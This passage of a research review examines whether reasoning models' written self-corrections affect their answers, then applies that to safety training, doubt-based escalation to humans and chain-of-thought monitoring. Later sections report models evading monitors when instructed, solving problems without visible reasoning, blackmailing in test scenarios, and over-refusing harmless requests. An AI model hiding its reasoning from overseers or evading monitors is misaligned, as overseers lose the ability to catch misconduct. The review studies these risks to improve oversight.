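In these experiments, the model reads an edited text and may simply copy an answer from it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how much this can mislead researchers. Garcia gave a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters written solutions to grade-school problems, each ending in a line such as "The answer is 24", and corrupted one third of the solution at a time.

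Corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. This test mostly detected where the answer appeared, rather than whether the model used the final steps to compute it. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

In another test, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The model was right 95% of the time when only the reasoning was wrong, but only 40% of the time when only the answer line was wrong. It followed wrong answer lines about as often whether or not it had written the solution itself.

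Larger models copied much less. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces followed the wrong line 98% of the time, compared with 30% for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the largest model Garcia tested.

Garcia did not examine the True-Thinking Score, which partly avoids the problem by cutting the trace after each step. But a step such as "So, 4.14 inches" contains the answer, so altering its number changes the text the model could copy. The step could therefore score highly even if the model had finished the calculation earlier. A double-check after that line could score low because the model can already copy the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, which fits both copying and real use.

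Garcia also tested what answers models give partway through a solution. In the prefix test, Qwen models wrote their own solutions to 200 problems, and Garcia cut each solution off after every step and asked for the answer. The early-stop test used 100 problems and fed in a known correct solution one step at a time. The table shows how often the answers were right. The prefix figures are for the 3-billion-parameter model.

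| Solution up to | Prefix test (model's own solution) | Early-stop test (correct solution) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.5% | 2% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 5% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 27% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 53% |
| Step 4 | 24% | 77% |
| End | 56% | 99% |

After the first step, the model could answer fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually got right. It therefore needed its written steps to reach an answer, even though it often ignored those steps when it read a finished solution with a wrong last line. These tests used ordinary models and multi-step arithmetic, whereas Boppana and colleagues used recall questions when they could read DeepSeek-R1's answer early. We can also learn little from the tests about text that comes after a first answer, where many double-checks occur.

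### Letting the model write on

A better test of self-correction changes an unfinished trace and lets the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants an error in the trace. In 27% of the continuations, an AI judge found that the model corrected the error in writing. In others, the model carried the error through to a wrong answer, or reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which the paper calls silent bypass. Because silent bypass occurs, a right answer after an error doesn't prove the model used a written correction. The planted errors were artificial, such as an abrupt announcement of a wrong multiple-choice answer, so models may handle their own mistakes differently.

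*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces a reasoning step with an incompatible one and has the model rewrite everything after it. On ten questions, the average step scored 0.41 out of 1 for being necessary and sufficient, so many of the steps were dispensable. The study also found that models seldom revise anything after their first answer. When the researchers explicitly asked for fuller reflection, models corrected 69.3% of the cases in which their self-correction had failed, though they would probably have corrected some of those on any further attempt.

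Resampling needs no planted text, because the model writes both versions. Bogdan and colleagues define the importance of a sentence s as the distance between two distributions of final answers:

importance(s) = D_KL[P(answer | s replaced) ‖ P(answer | s kept)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when it keeps a reconsideration and 50% of the time when it writes something else, and that whenever it is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. The importance of the reconsideration is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the model is right 90% of the time either way, the importance is 0.

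By this measure, sentences that organise the work, rather than those that calculate, influence the rest of the trace. A reconsideration that changes the plan can therefore strongly affect later reasoning and still have a True-Thinking Score near zero. Deleted ideas often return, so Macar and colleagues use a stricter version of the measure that counts only continuations in which the idea does not reappear.

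### Banning the words

If a model needs words such as "wait" to reconsider, banning them should lower its accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes NoWait, a method that makes it almost impossible for models to write 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe".

| Model and test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Change in length |
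|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.25% | 95.50% | −30% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.33% | 71.33% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 68.00% | −31% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.33% | 83.33% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 64.44% | −14% |
| Kimi-VL, EMMA-mini (problems with images) | 34.75% | 27.50% | −60% |

On the mathematics tests, the ban shortened traces and had no consistent effect on accuracy. Each model attempted the 30 problems in each AIME set five times, so a 2-point change is only three answers out of 150. Responses that reached the length limit counted as wrong, which favored shorter traces. Accuracy fell more on image problems.

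The models still reconsidered their reasoning when the words were banned. In one case, Qwen3-32B found that a root of an equation was invalid and discarded it. The results therefore show that models can often do without these particular words, but not that they can do without reconsidering.

In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned 35 reflection markers in two small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. As a control, they banned ordinary words such as "near" and "large" instead. On a broad reasoning test, the 7-billion-parameter model got 63.7% right with no words banned, 66.0% without the markers and 61.5% without the ordinary words. The gain therefore doesn't come from banning words in general.

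Without the markers, the smaller model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 15.1% to 10.1%. Yu and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which again favours anything that shortens a trace. On grade-school problems, an AI judge classified almost all of the larger model's reflective responses as still reflective under the ban. Simply asking the models to avoid the markers sometimes made "wait" more common.

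*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival way to shorten traces, argues that a blanket ban like NoWait can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. The drops in accuracy on image problems and in the smallest model support this, but the results for larger models on mathematics mostly don't.

### Adding "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *s1*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces, then added "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop. This technique, which they call budget forcing, raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57% (from 15 problems to 17).

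Later work found that adding "Wait" does not reliably improve accuracy. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the same model improved after the fourth added "Wait" and got worse after the fifth. Most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from the other half of budget forcing, cutting traces short, which lowers accuracy at small budgets. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), researchers added "Wait" to traces from a Qwen3.5 model that had trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model wrote more, but the extra tokens did not restore the usual gains from longer reasoning.

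The effect of the words also depends on what else is in the model's input. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took traces that two models had written with a long input and added "Wait, let's check everything again." Both models became more accurate. They checked for longer, and their accuracy rose more, when the researchers removed the long input but kept the same trace.

These experiments do not compare "Wait" with neutral text, so the gains could come from making the model continue. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) makes that comparison in two models that process images. Its measures of how much the earlier reasoning influenced the new answer changed by at most 0.8 percentage points when a neutral opening replaced the reflective one. Removing the earlier reasoning had a much larger effect. The models corrected 46% to 61% of their mistakes when given only the prompt again, compared with 21% to 42% when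 their faulty reasoning was still included.

### Why the same prompt can help or harm

The average effect of adding "Wait" can hide large differences between traces. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) had a model answer AIME 2025 problems, then repeatedly added "Wait", let it reflect for up to 100 or 1,000 tokens, and had it answer again. They used 20 continuations to estimate the chance of success after each round.

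In some cases, this chance rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while in others it stayed the same or fell. "Below 5%" means that none of the 20 continuations succeeded. The true rate could still have been as high as 14%, but even then the largest gains are too big to be sampling noise. The gains may not come from finding errors, though, because the model could also continue solving the problem during the reflection, and there was no neutral prompt for comparison.

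They also estimated a 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of success before and after its unprompted self-corrections. Most corrections changed that chance little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. The analysis covered only traces that ended correctly, so it probably makes corrections look more helpful than they are overall.

Wolf and colleagues offer a theory of when reflection should help. If a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, a single attempt succeeds only about 0.1% of the time. After a failed attempt, the model identifies a wrong step and becomes less likely to repeat it:

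new score = original score − η × (number of times the step was identified as wrong)

The score determines how likely the model is to choose the step, and η sets how strongly it responds to each reflection. With η = 1, three reflections cut the odds of choosing the step over an alternative by a factor of about 20.

If reflections identify the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, because rejecting an early step also rejects everything that could follow from it. If reflections find only mistakes in the second half of the solution, they don't improve the first step until the model has ruled out all the late mistakes. For a 30-step solution, that can take more than 32,000 attempts.

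Models often return to reasoning they have already rejected, contrary to the theory's assumption. With ordinary random sampling, this happened in 48% of failed traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 38% from a 7-billion-parameter model and 28% from a 14-billion-parameter one. When a model writes that a line of reasoning is wrong and then takes it up again, it isn't using the correction.

### What happens before the model writes "wait"

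A model passes its input through a stack of layers before it produces probabilities for the next token. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier layers to show which words each layer ranks as most likely. They used it on two models' solutions to grade-school problems, at the points where the model was about to write "Wait" (535 in one model and 1,553 in the other). They also compared activations after requests for detailed reasoning with activations after requests for concise reasoning. Together, the analyses suggest three stages.

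| Stage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Words that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent control | Layers 8–15 | Layers 11–22 | "detailed" or "concise" |
| Semantic pivot | Layers 16–21 | Layers 23–27 | "but" or "so" |
| Overt behaviour | Layers 22–27 | Layers 28–35 | "wait" |

To test whether the early stage influences the later ones, Du and colleagues steered the latent-control layers towards "detailed". This made words like "but" more likely relative to words like "so" in the middle layers, made "wait" more likely in the last layers, and lengthened responses. Steering towards "concise" had the opposite effects. Adding "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt shifted the word probabilities in the same directions as steering. In one model, the steering results also held for "hmm" and for medical questions.

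This is good evidence that a general tendency to write more or less can make "wait" more or less likely. Du and colleagues compare the process to human metacognition, which goes further than their results. The direction they used comes from instructions about detail, so it may not involve checking for errors. They also looked only at moments when the model wrote a marker, so similar shifts in the middle layers might occur at the start of many other sentences.

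The word has other causes too. The injected-error test in *Inherited, Not Invented* showed that a planted mistake makes it more likely, and Cheng and colleagues triggered it by lowering a model's confidence. *OPD-Aha* (2026) describes a less direct cause in models that learn to reason about images. Training made the model less likely to continue an explanation that didn't fit the picture. The total probability of reflective words also fell, but by less, so they became more likely relative to the faulty continuation.

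Why a model writes "wait" is a separate question from how the word affects its answer. A model may write it only because the prompt asked for detail and then find a real mistake while rereading its work. It may also write it in response to a real mistake and then return to the same faulty reasoning. With budget forcing, the experimenter rather than the model supplies the word, but it can still change the answer. Du and colleagues measured how likely the models were to write markers and how long their responses were, but not whether their answers improved.

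### Three versions of the same trace

To measure the effect of a reconsideration, an experimenter could take a trace in which the model reconsidered and cut it just before that passage. The model would then continue many times from each of three versions. One keeps the reconsideration, one replaces it with neutral text of equal length, such as a restatement of the problem, and one has neither. The results might look like this:

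| Version | Correct, out of 200 continuations |
|---|---|
| With the reconsideration | 120 (60%) |
| With neutral text of equal length | 90 (45%) |
| With neither | 80 (40%) |

In this invented case, the content of the reconsideration adds 15 percentage points and the extra text adds 5. The standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so the effect of the content is clear but the effect of the extra text could be chance. Swapping only the word "wait" for a neutral opening would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the reasoning that follows it.

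The neutral text should come from the same model, because Macar and colleagues found that sentences from elsewhere can have much weaker effects. In the version with neither, the model may still reconsider a few lines later. Allowing this tests whether the particular passage mattered, while resampling until the model no longer reconsiders tests whether it needed to reconsider at all. The experimenter should also analyse traces with right and wrong current answers separately, because corrections and new mistakes could cancel out if combined.

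Even a clear gain wouldn't show that the model used the result of its correction, because the passage might have helped in some other way. Testing for use would require the use test from the first section, with two changes. The experimenter should remove any stated answer that the model could copy, and should let the model continue writing instead of forcing it to answer.

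## What does this mean for safety methods that rely on self-correction?

Some developers train models to reconsider a harmful request before answering it. A system can also treat written doubt as a cue to call in a human, and an overseer can read whole traces for mistakes or misconduct. These uses depend on different properties of a self-correction, so a self-correction that is useless for one purpose may be good enough for another.

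### Training a model to reconsider a harmful request

This use depends on a version of the accuracy test in which a safe response takes the place of a correct answer.

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Given a harmful request, these models usually restate it first, and the next sentence tends to indicate whether the response will be safe. The response is usually safe after a sentence like "Hmm, this is concerning", and usually harmful after one that starts planning an answer. Zhou and colleagues call the first kind of sentence a safety "aha moment".

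The models often failed to act on their own restatements of requests. Zhou and colleagues took 148 restatements from cases in which a safety-trained model had given a harmful response, and asked the same model to judge each request from the restatement alone. It correctly judged 80.4% of them unsafe, but because all the requests were harmful, a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

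SafeKey adds two training tasks to ordinary fine-tuning on examples of safe responses. In the first, small classifiers use the model's activations before the key sentence to predict whether the request is harmful, and training adjusts the model to make this prediction easier. In the second, the model must write the key sentence with the request hidden, using only its restatement of the request. The table shows the average share of harmful responses on six tests and how often the models answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

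| Model and measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, harmful responses | 51.9% | 25.6% | 17.8% |
| 7 billion, harmless requests answered | 94.4% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| 8 billion, harmful responses | 49.5% | 23.2% | 16.3% |
| 8 billion, harmless requests answered | 96.8% | 82.6% | 78.2% |
| 14 billion, harmful responses | 36.9% | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| 14 billion, harmless requests answered | 97.4% | 87.4% | 83.2% |

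The models also refused more harmless requests, so they may simply have become more likely to refuse any request. The d′ formula from the injected-error test allows a rough check if we count avoiding a harmful response as a hit and refusing a harmless request as a false alarm. For the smallest model, d′ is about 1.5 originally, 1.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5 with SafeKey. In all three model sizes, d′ is slightly lower with SafeKey than it was originally. This gives no evidence that the models got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but it isn't conclusive, because only the harmful requests included attacks designed to mislead the model.

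Averaged over the three models, SafeKey improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 7.1 points, and the classifier exercise alone accounted for about 6.5 of them. Extra training on the wording of the key sentence barely helped. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from what the model represents internally before it writes the sentence. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the response would still be safe if the sentence were deleted.

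### Does safety depend on the written reconsideration?

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover from bad reasoning. Their method, RECAP, begins half of the safety examples with up to 500 words of another model's reasoning. This reasoning is unsafe when the request is harmful and leads to a refusal when the request is harmless. The reward depends on the final response, so the model gets little reward if it continues the flawed reasoning.

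Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on written corrections did not make models better at correcting themselves. RECAP supplies only a flawed start to the reasoning, and the model has to correct it. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the model ended up less safe than with no inserted text, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning.

The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests. It shows the share of safe responses and, in the last row, a helpfulness score.

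| Test | 8B model, ordinary | 8B model, RECAP | 14B model, ordinary | 14B model, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| The same, after an unsafe start | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| The same, with the whole trace replaced | 70.3% | 98.1% | 73.5% | 96.5% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

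RECAP made the smaller model both safer and more helpful, which a greater readiness to refuse could not do.

The test that replaced the whole trace comes closest to removing the reconsideration. The models had to respond immediately after unsafe reasoning they hadn't written, with no chance to write "wait", and their responses were still almost always safe. Letting them continue the trace raised the share of safe responses by only 0.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one, or roughly two and five of the 313 requests. So on openly harmful requests, safety hardly depended on a written reconsideration.

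Disguised requests may be different, because the model has to work out what the user wants before it can object. In one trace, the RECAP model decoded a request for a weapon part, written in unusual characters, then wrote "But wait" and moved towards a refusal. The model with ordinary training decoded the same request and carried on. Across a set of disguised requests, 74.2% of RECAP's traces contained self-reflection, compared with 43.9% for ordinary training. But Peng and colleagues did not remove these reflections, so RECAP may have increased both reflection and safe responses without one causing the other.

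Written reconsideration can matter for safety in other settings. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenarios, the model's own sentences of doubt sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Before relying on reconsideration as a safeguard, a developer should run the three-version comparison from the previous section on the model's own traces, using disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. If the responses are equally safe without the reconsideration, it isn't what makes the model safe, though the training may still have worked.

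### Doubt as a reason to call a human

Written doubt can be a useful warning even if it doesn't change anything. A marker could fail all four tests and still appear more often before wrong answers than before right ones. The belief test is the most relevant of the four, since doubt is more likely to predict errors if it follows the model's internal uncertainty, but an operator needs to know the rates of missed errors and false alarms.

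Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count two kinds of phrase in a trace. Hedges, such as "maybe", express doubt. Verification phrases, such as "let me check", act on it. They combine the counts as:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (verification phrases + 1)

A trace with three hedges and two checks scores 1, and one with three hedges and no checks scores 3. The test of this score covered 5,455 answers to multiple-choice questions from seven models. Answers whose traces contained no hedges were right 96.1% of the time, but such traces were much more common in some models than in others.

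| Model | Traces without a hedge | Correct when there was no hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 57.1% (4 of 7) |

Claude and Gemini provided only summaries of their reasoning, so their hedge counts also depend on what the summary leaves out.

Pandey and colleagues' full rule accepts an answer at once if the trace contains no hedges. Otherwise, it combines the ratio with the confidence the model states, after adjusting both for what is normal for that model:

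score = (average ratio − this ratio) / spread of ratios + (this confidence − average confidence) / spread of confidence

The spreads are standard deviations. Suppose a model's ratio averages 2 with a spread of 1, and its stated confidence averages 90% with a spread of 5 points. A trace with a ratio of 1 and a confidence of 80% scores 1 − 2 = −1. The default rule accepts scores of 0 or more, so this answer would go to a human.

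With this rule, the models answered 71% of the questions and got 89.7% of those right, up from 80.5% without it. This implies that traces with at least one hedge were still right about three-quarters of the time. As in the injected-error test, the absence of doubt is more informative than its presence.

The markers need calibration for every model version, because training can change how often a model hedges without changing how often it is wrong. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, one small model stopped writing "wait" during reinforcement learning while its accuracy nearly doubled. A rule that alerted a human after every "wait" would have stopped alerting anyone, even though about a fifth of the answers were still wrong. Models also use different words (NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron uses "but", for example), so Pandey and colleagues build a separate list of phrases for each model from 90 of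 its traces.

Those 90 traces aren't paired with correct answers, so an operator can use them to measure how often a model hedges, but not whether its hedges still predict errors. To check that, the operator would have to test each new version on tasks with known outcomes, preferably similar to those it will face in use. The sample also has to be large, because even 4 errors in 200 unhedged answers would be compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

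A calibrated marker of doubt, such as a hedge, may catch honest mistakes but miss deliberate harm. A model that has settled on a harmful action might have no doubts to write down, so a rule that accepts every trace containing no hedges would let the action through. Developers who penalise a model for calling in humans too often could also teach it to stop hedging.

### Reading a trace to judge the reasoning

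Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for reading reasoning traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Reasoning models think in human language, so an overseer can look in their traces for an intention to misbehave. The researchers expect this method to miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

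An overseer who wants to know why a model reached its answer needs the steps in the trace to pass the use test. The overseer also has to recognise which steps mattered, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult this is. In one geometry trace, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and later "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first check changed nothing, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

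They measured this by resampling 50 continuations from each point in a trace, but unlike Bogdan and colleagues, they kept continuations that repeated the step. A step that leaves the probability unchanged may therefore still be necessary, if the model was very likely to write it anyway.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues then asked language models to find the important steps from the text alone. In the main comparison, on mathematics traces from a small Qwen model with its reasoning mode off, only about 2% of steps shifted the probability by more than 10 points. The best untrained judge achieved one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise would allow. Trained judges did better on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where 55% to 60% of the more capable judges' top picks were important, compared with only 8% to 16% on traces that ended correctly. So even trained judges seldom identified the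 step that led the model to the right answer.

### Can a detailed trace mislead an overseer?

A model's account of how carefully it checked its work might make an overseer too trusting. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five AI overseers. Each had to accept or reject a restaurant recommendation that either met all the user's requirements or violated one. The overseers always saw customer reviews, including one that exposed any violation. Only the accompanying trace varied, from no trace to a long one that included a claim to have double-checked the violated requirement.

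The overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the trace contained. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant, they also rejected more of the good recommendations, from 39% with no trace to 60% with the longest. In signal-detection terms, their sensitivity stayed roughly the same and their criterion moved towards rejection. The effect was largest in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two Claude models changed much less.

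Naming the restaurant in each review reduced Qwen3-Next's false rejections with the longest trace to 65%. Its average confidence was 94 out of 100 both when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and when it correctly accepted one, so confidence didn't help identify the false rejections.

The traces came from templates and contained claims of checking rather than real self-corrections. The evidence against a bad recommendation was also always visible. An overseer might still be too trusting when it has to rely on the trace because the error is hidden or too hard to verify. The experiment included no human overseers. They might also mistake the satisfaction of following a neat correction for evidence that it is right, as the Eureka heuristic would suggest. Before relying on an overseer, an organisation should test it on both good and flawed work, with and without the traces, and measure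 missed errors and false alarms separately.

### When a decorative correction is still informative

An overseer can learn something from a correction even if it has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model's internal computation has already ruled out deleting a user's files when the model writes, "Wait, this would erase the only backup." The sentence would fail the use test because removing it would change nothing, but it correctly shows that the model has recognised the danger. That may be enough for an overseer who needs a warning rather than an explanation.

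A model can also correct itself without writing anything about it. An overseer who takes the absence of a "wait" to mean that the model didn't reconsider would then be wrong.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish whether a trace reflects the model's computation from whether a monitor can use it. In a study of security vulnerabilities, they found that information inside the models influenced their behaviour, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. In another study, some prompts hinted that an authority favoured a particular answer. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, although seven kinds of analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. This result shows that a monitor can be useful before anyone understands the mechanism, but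 the failure to find one doesn't prove that the text was decorative.

Monitoring can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in four Qwen and Gemma models. Passing the use test therefore does not show that an overseer will understand the trace.

Training may help safety methods that rely on self-correction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encouraged models to keep as much information as possible about their outputs in their reasoning traces. Monitors then predicted the models' behaviour better on three safety benchmarks, and more of the reasoning had a measurable effect on the outcome.

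### Are current models getting harder to monitor?

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

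OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models solved only problems that would take such a student six minutes or less. This is the finding that matters most for self-correction, because a model that can solve such problems without writing may also be able to try an approach, reject it and find another without leaving any sign in the trace. AISI's test measured only the answers, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

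AISI also found that recent models, when instructed to, can evade some monitors more often than earlier models could. According to OpenAI's report on Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Checking that one model's reasoning traces are reliable therefore doesn't justify relying on its successor's.

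### How far do results from mathematics carry over?

Most experiments on self-correction use mathematics because the answers are easy to check. A safety decision can go wrong through harmful help or needless refusal. The reasoning behind it may contain no contradiction to prompt a second look, because a plan to do something harmful can be free of errors.

Peng and colleagues ran similar tests in safety and mathematics. They took the first 200 words of traces from their weakest model and had four stronger models continue them. On average, the share of safe responses fell from 58% to 37%, while accuracy in mathematics fell only from 86% to 82%. This seems to suggest that models recover far better in mathematics than in safety.

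But the weak model gave unsafe responses to 86% of the harmful requests and got only 22% of the mathematics problems wrong, which means far fewer of its mathematical openings were bad. If only the openings from failed responses did damage, each bad opening lowered the success rate by about 25 points in safety and 16 in mathematics. The real gap may be even smaller, because a solution that ends with the wrong answer can still be correct for its first 200 words.

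Du, Hoyle and colleagues studied moral judgements by giving a small reasoning model 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. In 58% of the model's responses, at least one step clearly changed the probability of its verdict. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. A trace can therefore look like careful moral reasoning even when the prompt has largely determined the verdict.

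The lessons about method from mathematics probably carry over to other tasks better than any particular rate does. Neither the way a model learned to write "wait" nor the weak effect of inserting a foreign sentence depends on the task being mathematical. But how often models correct themselves, and how often that helps, differs between mathematics, crosswords and rebuses, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on competition problems will hold when a model decides whether to delete a file or report a crime.
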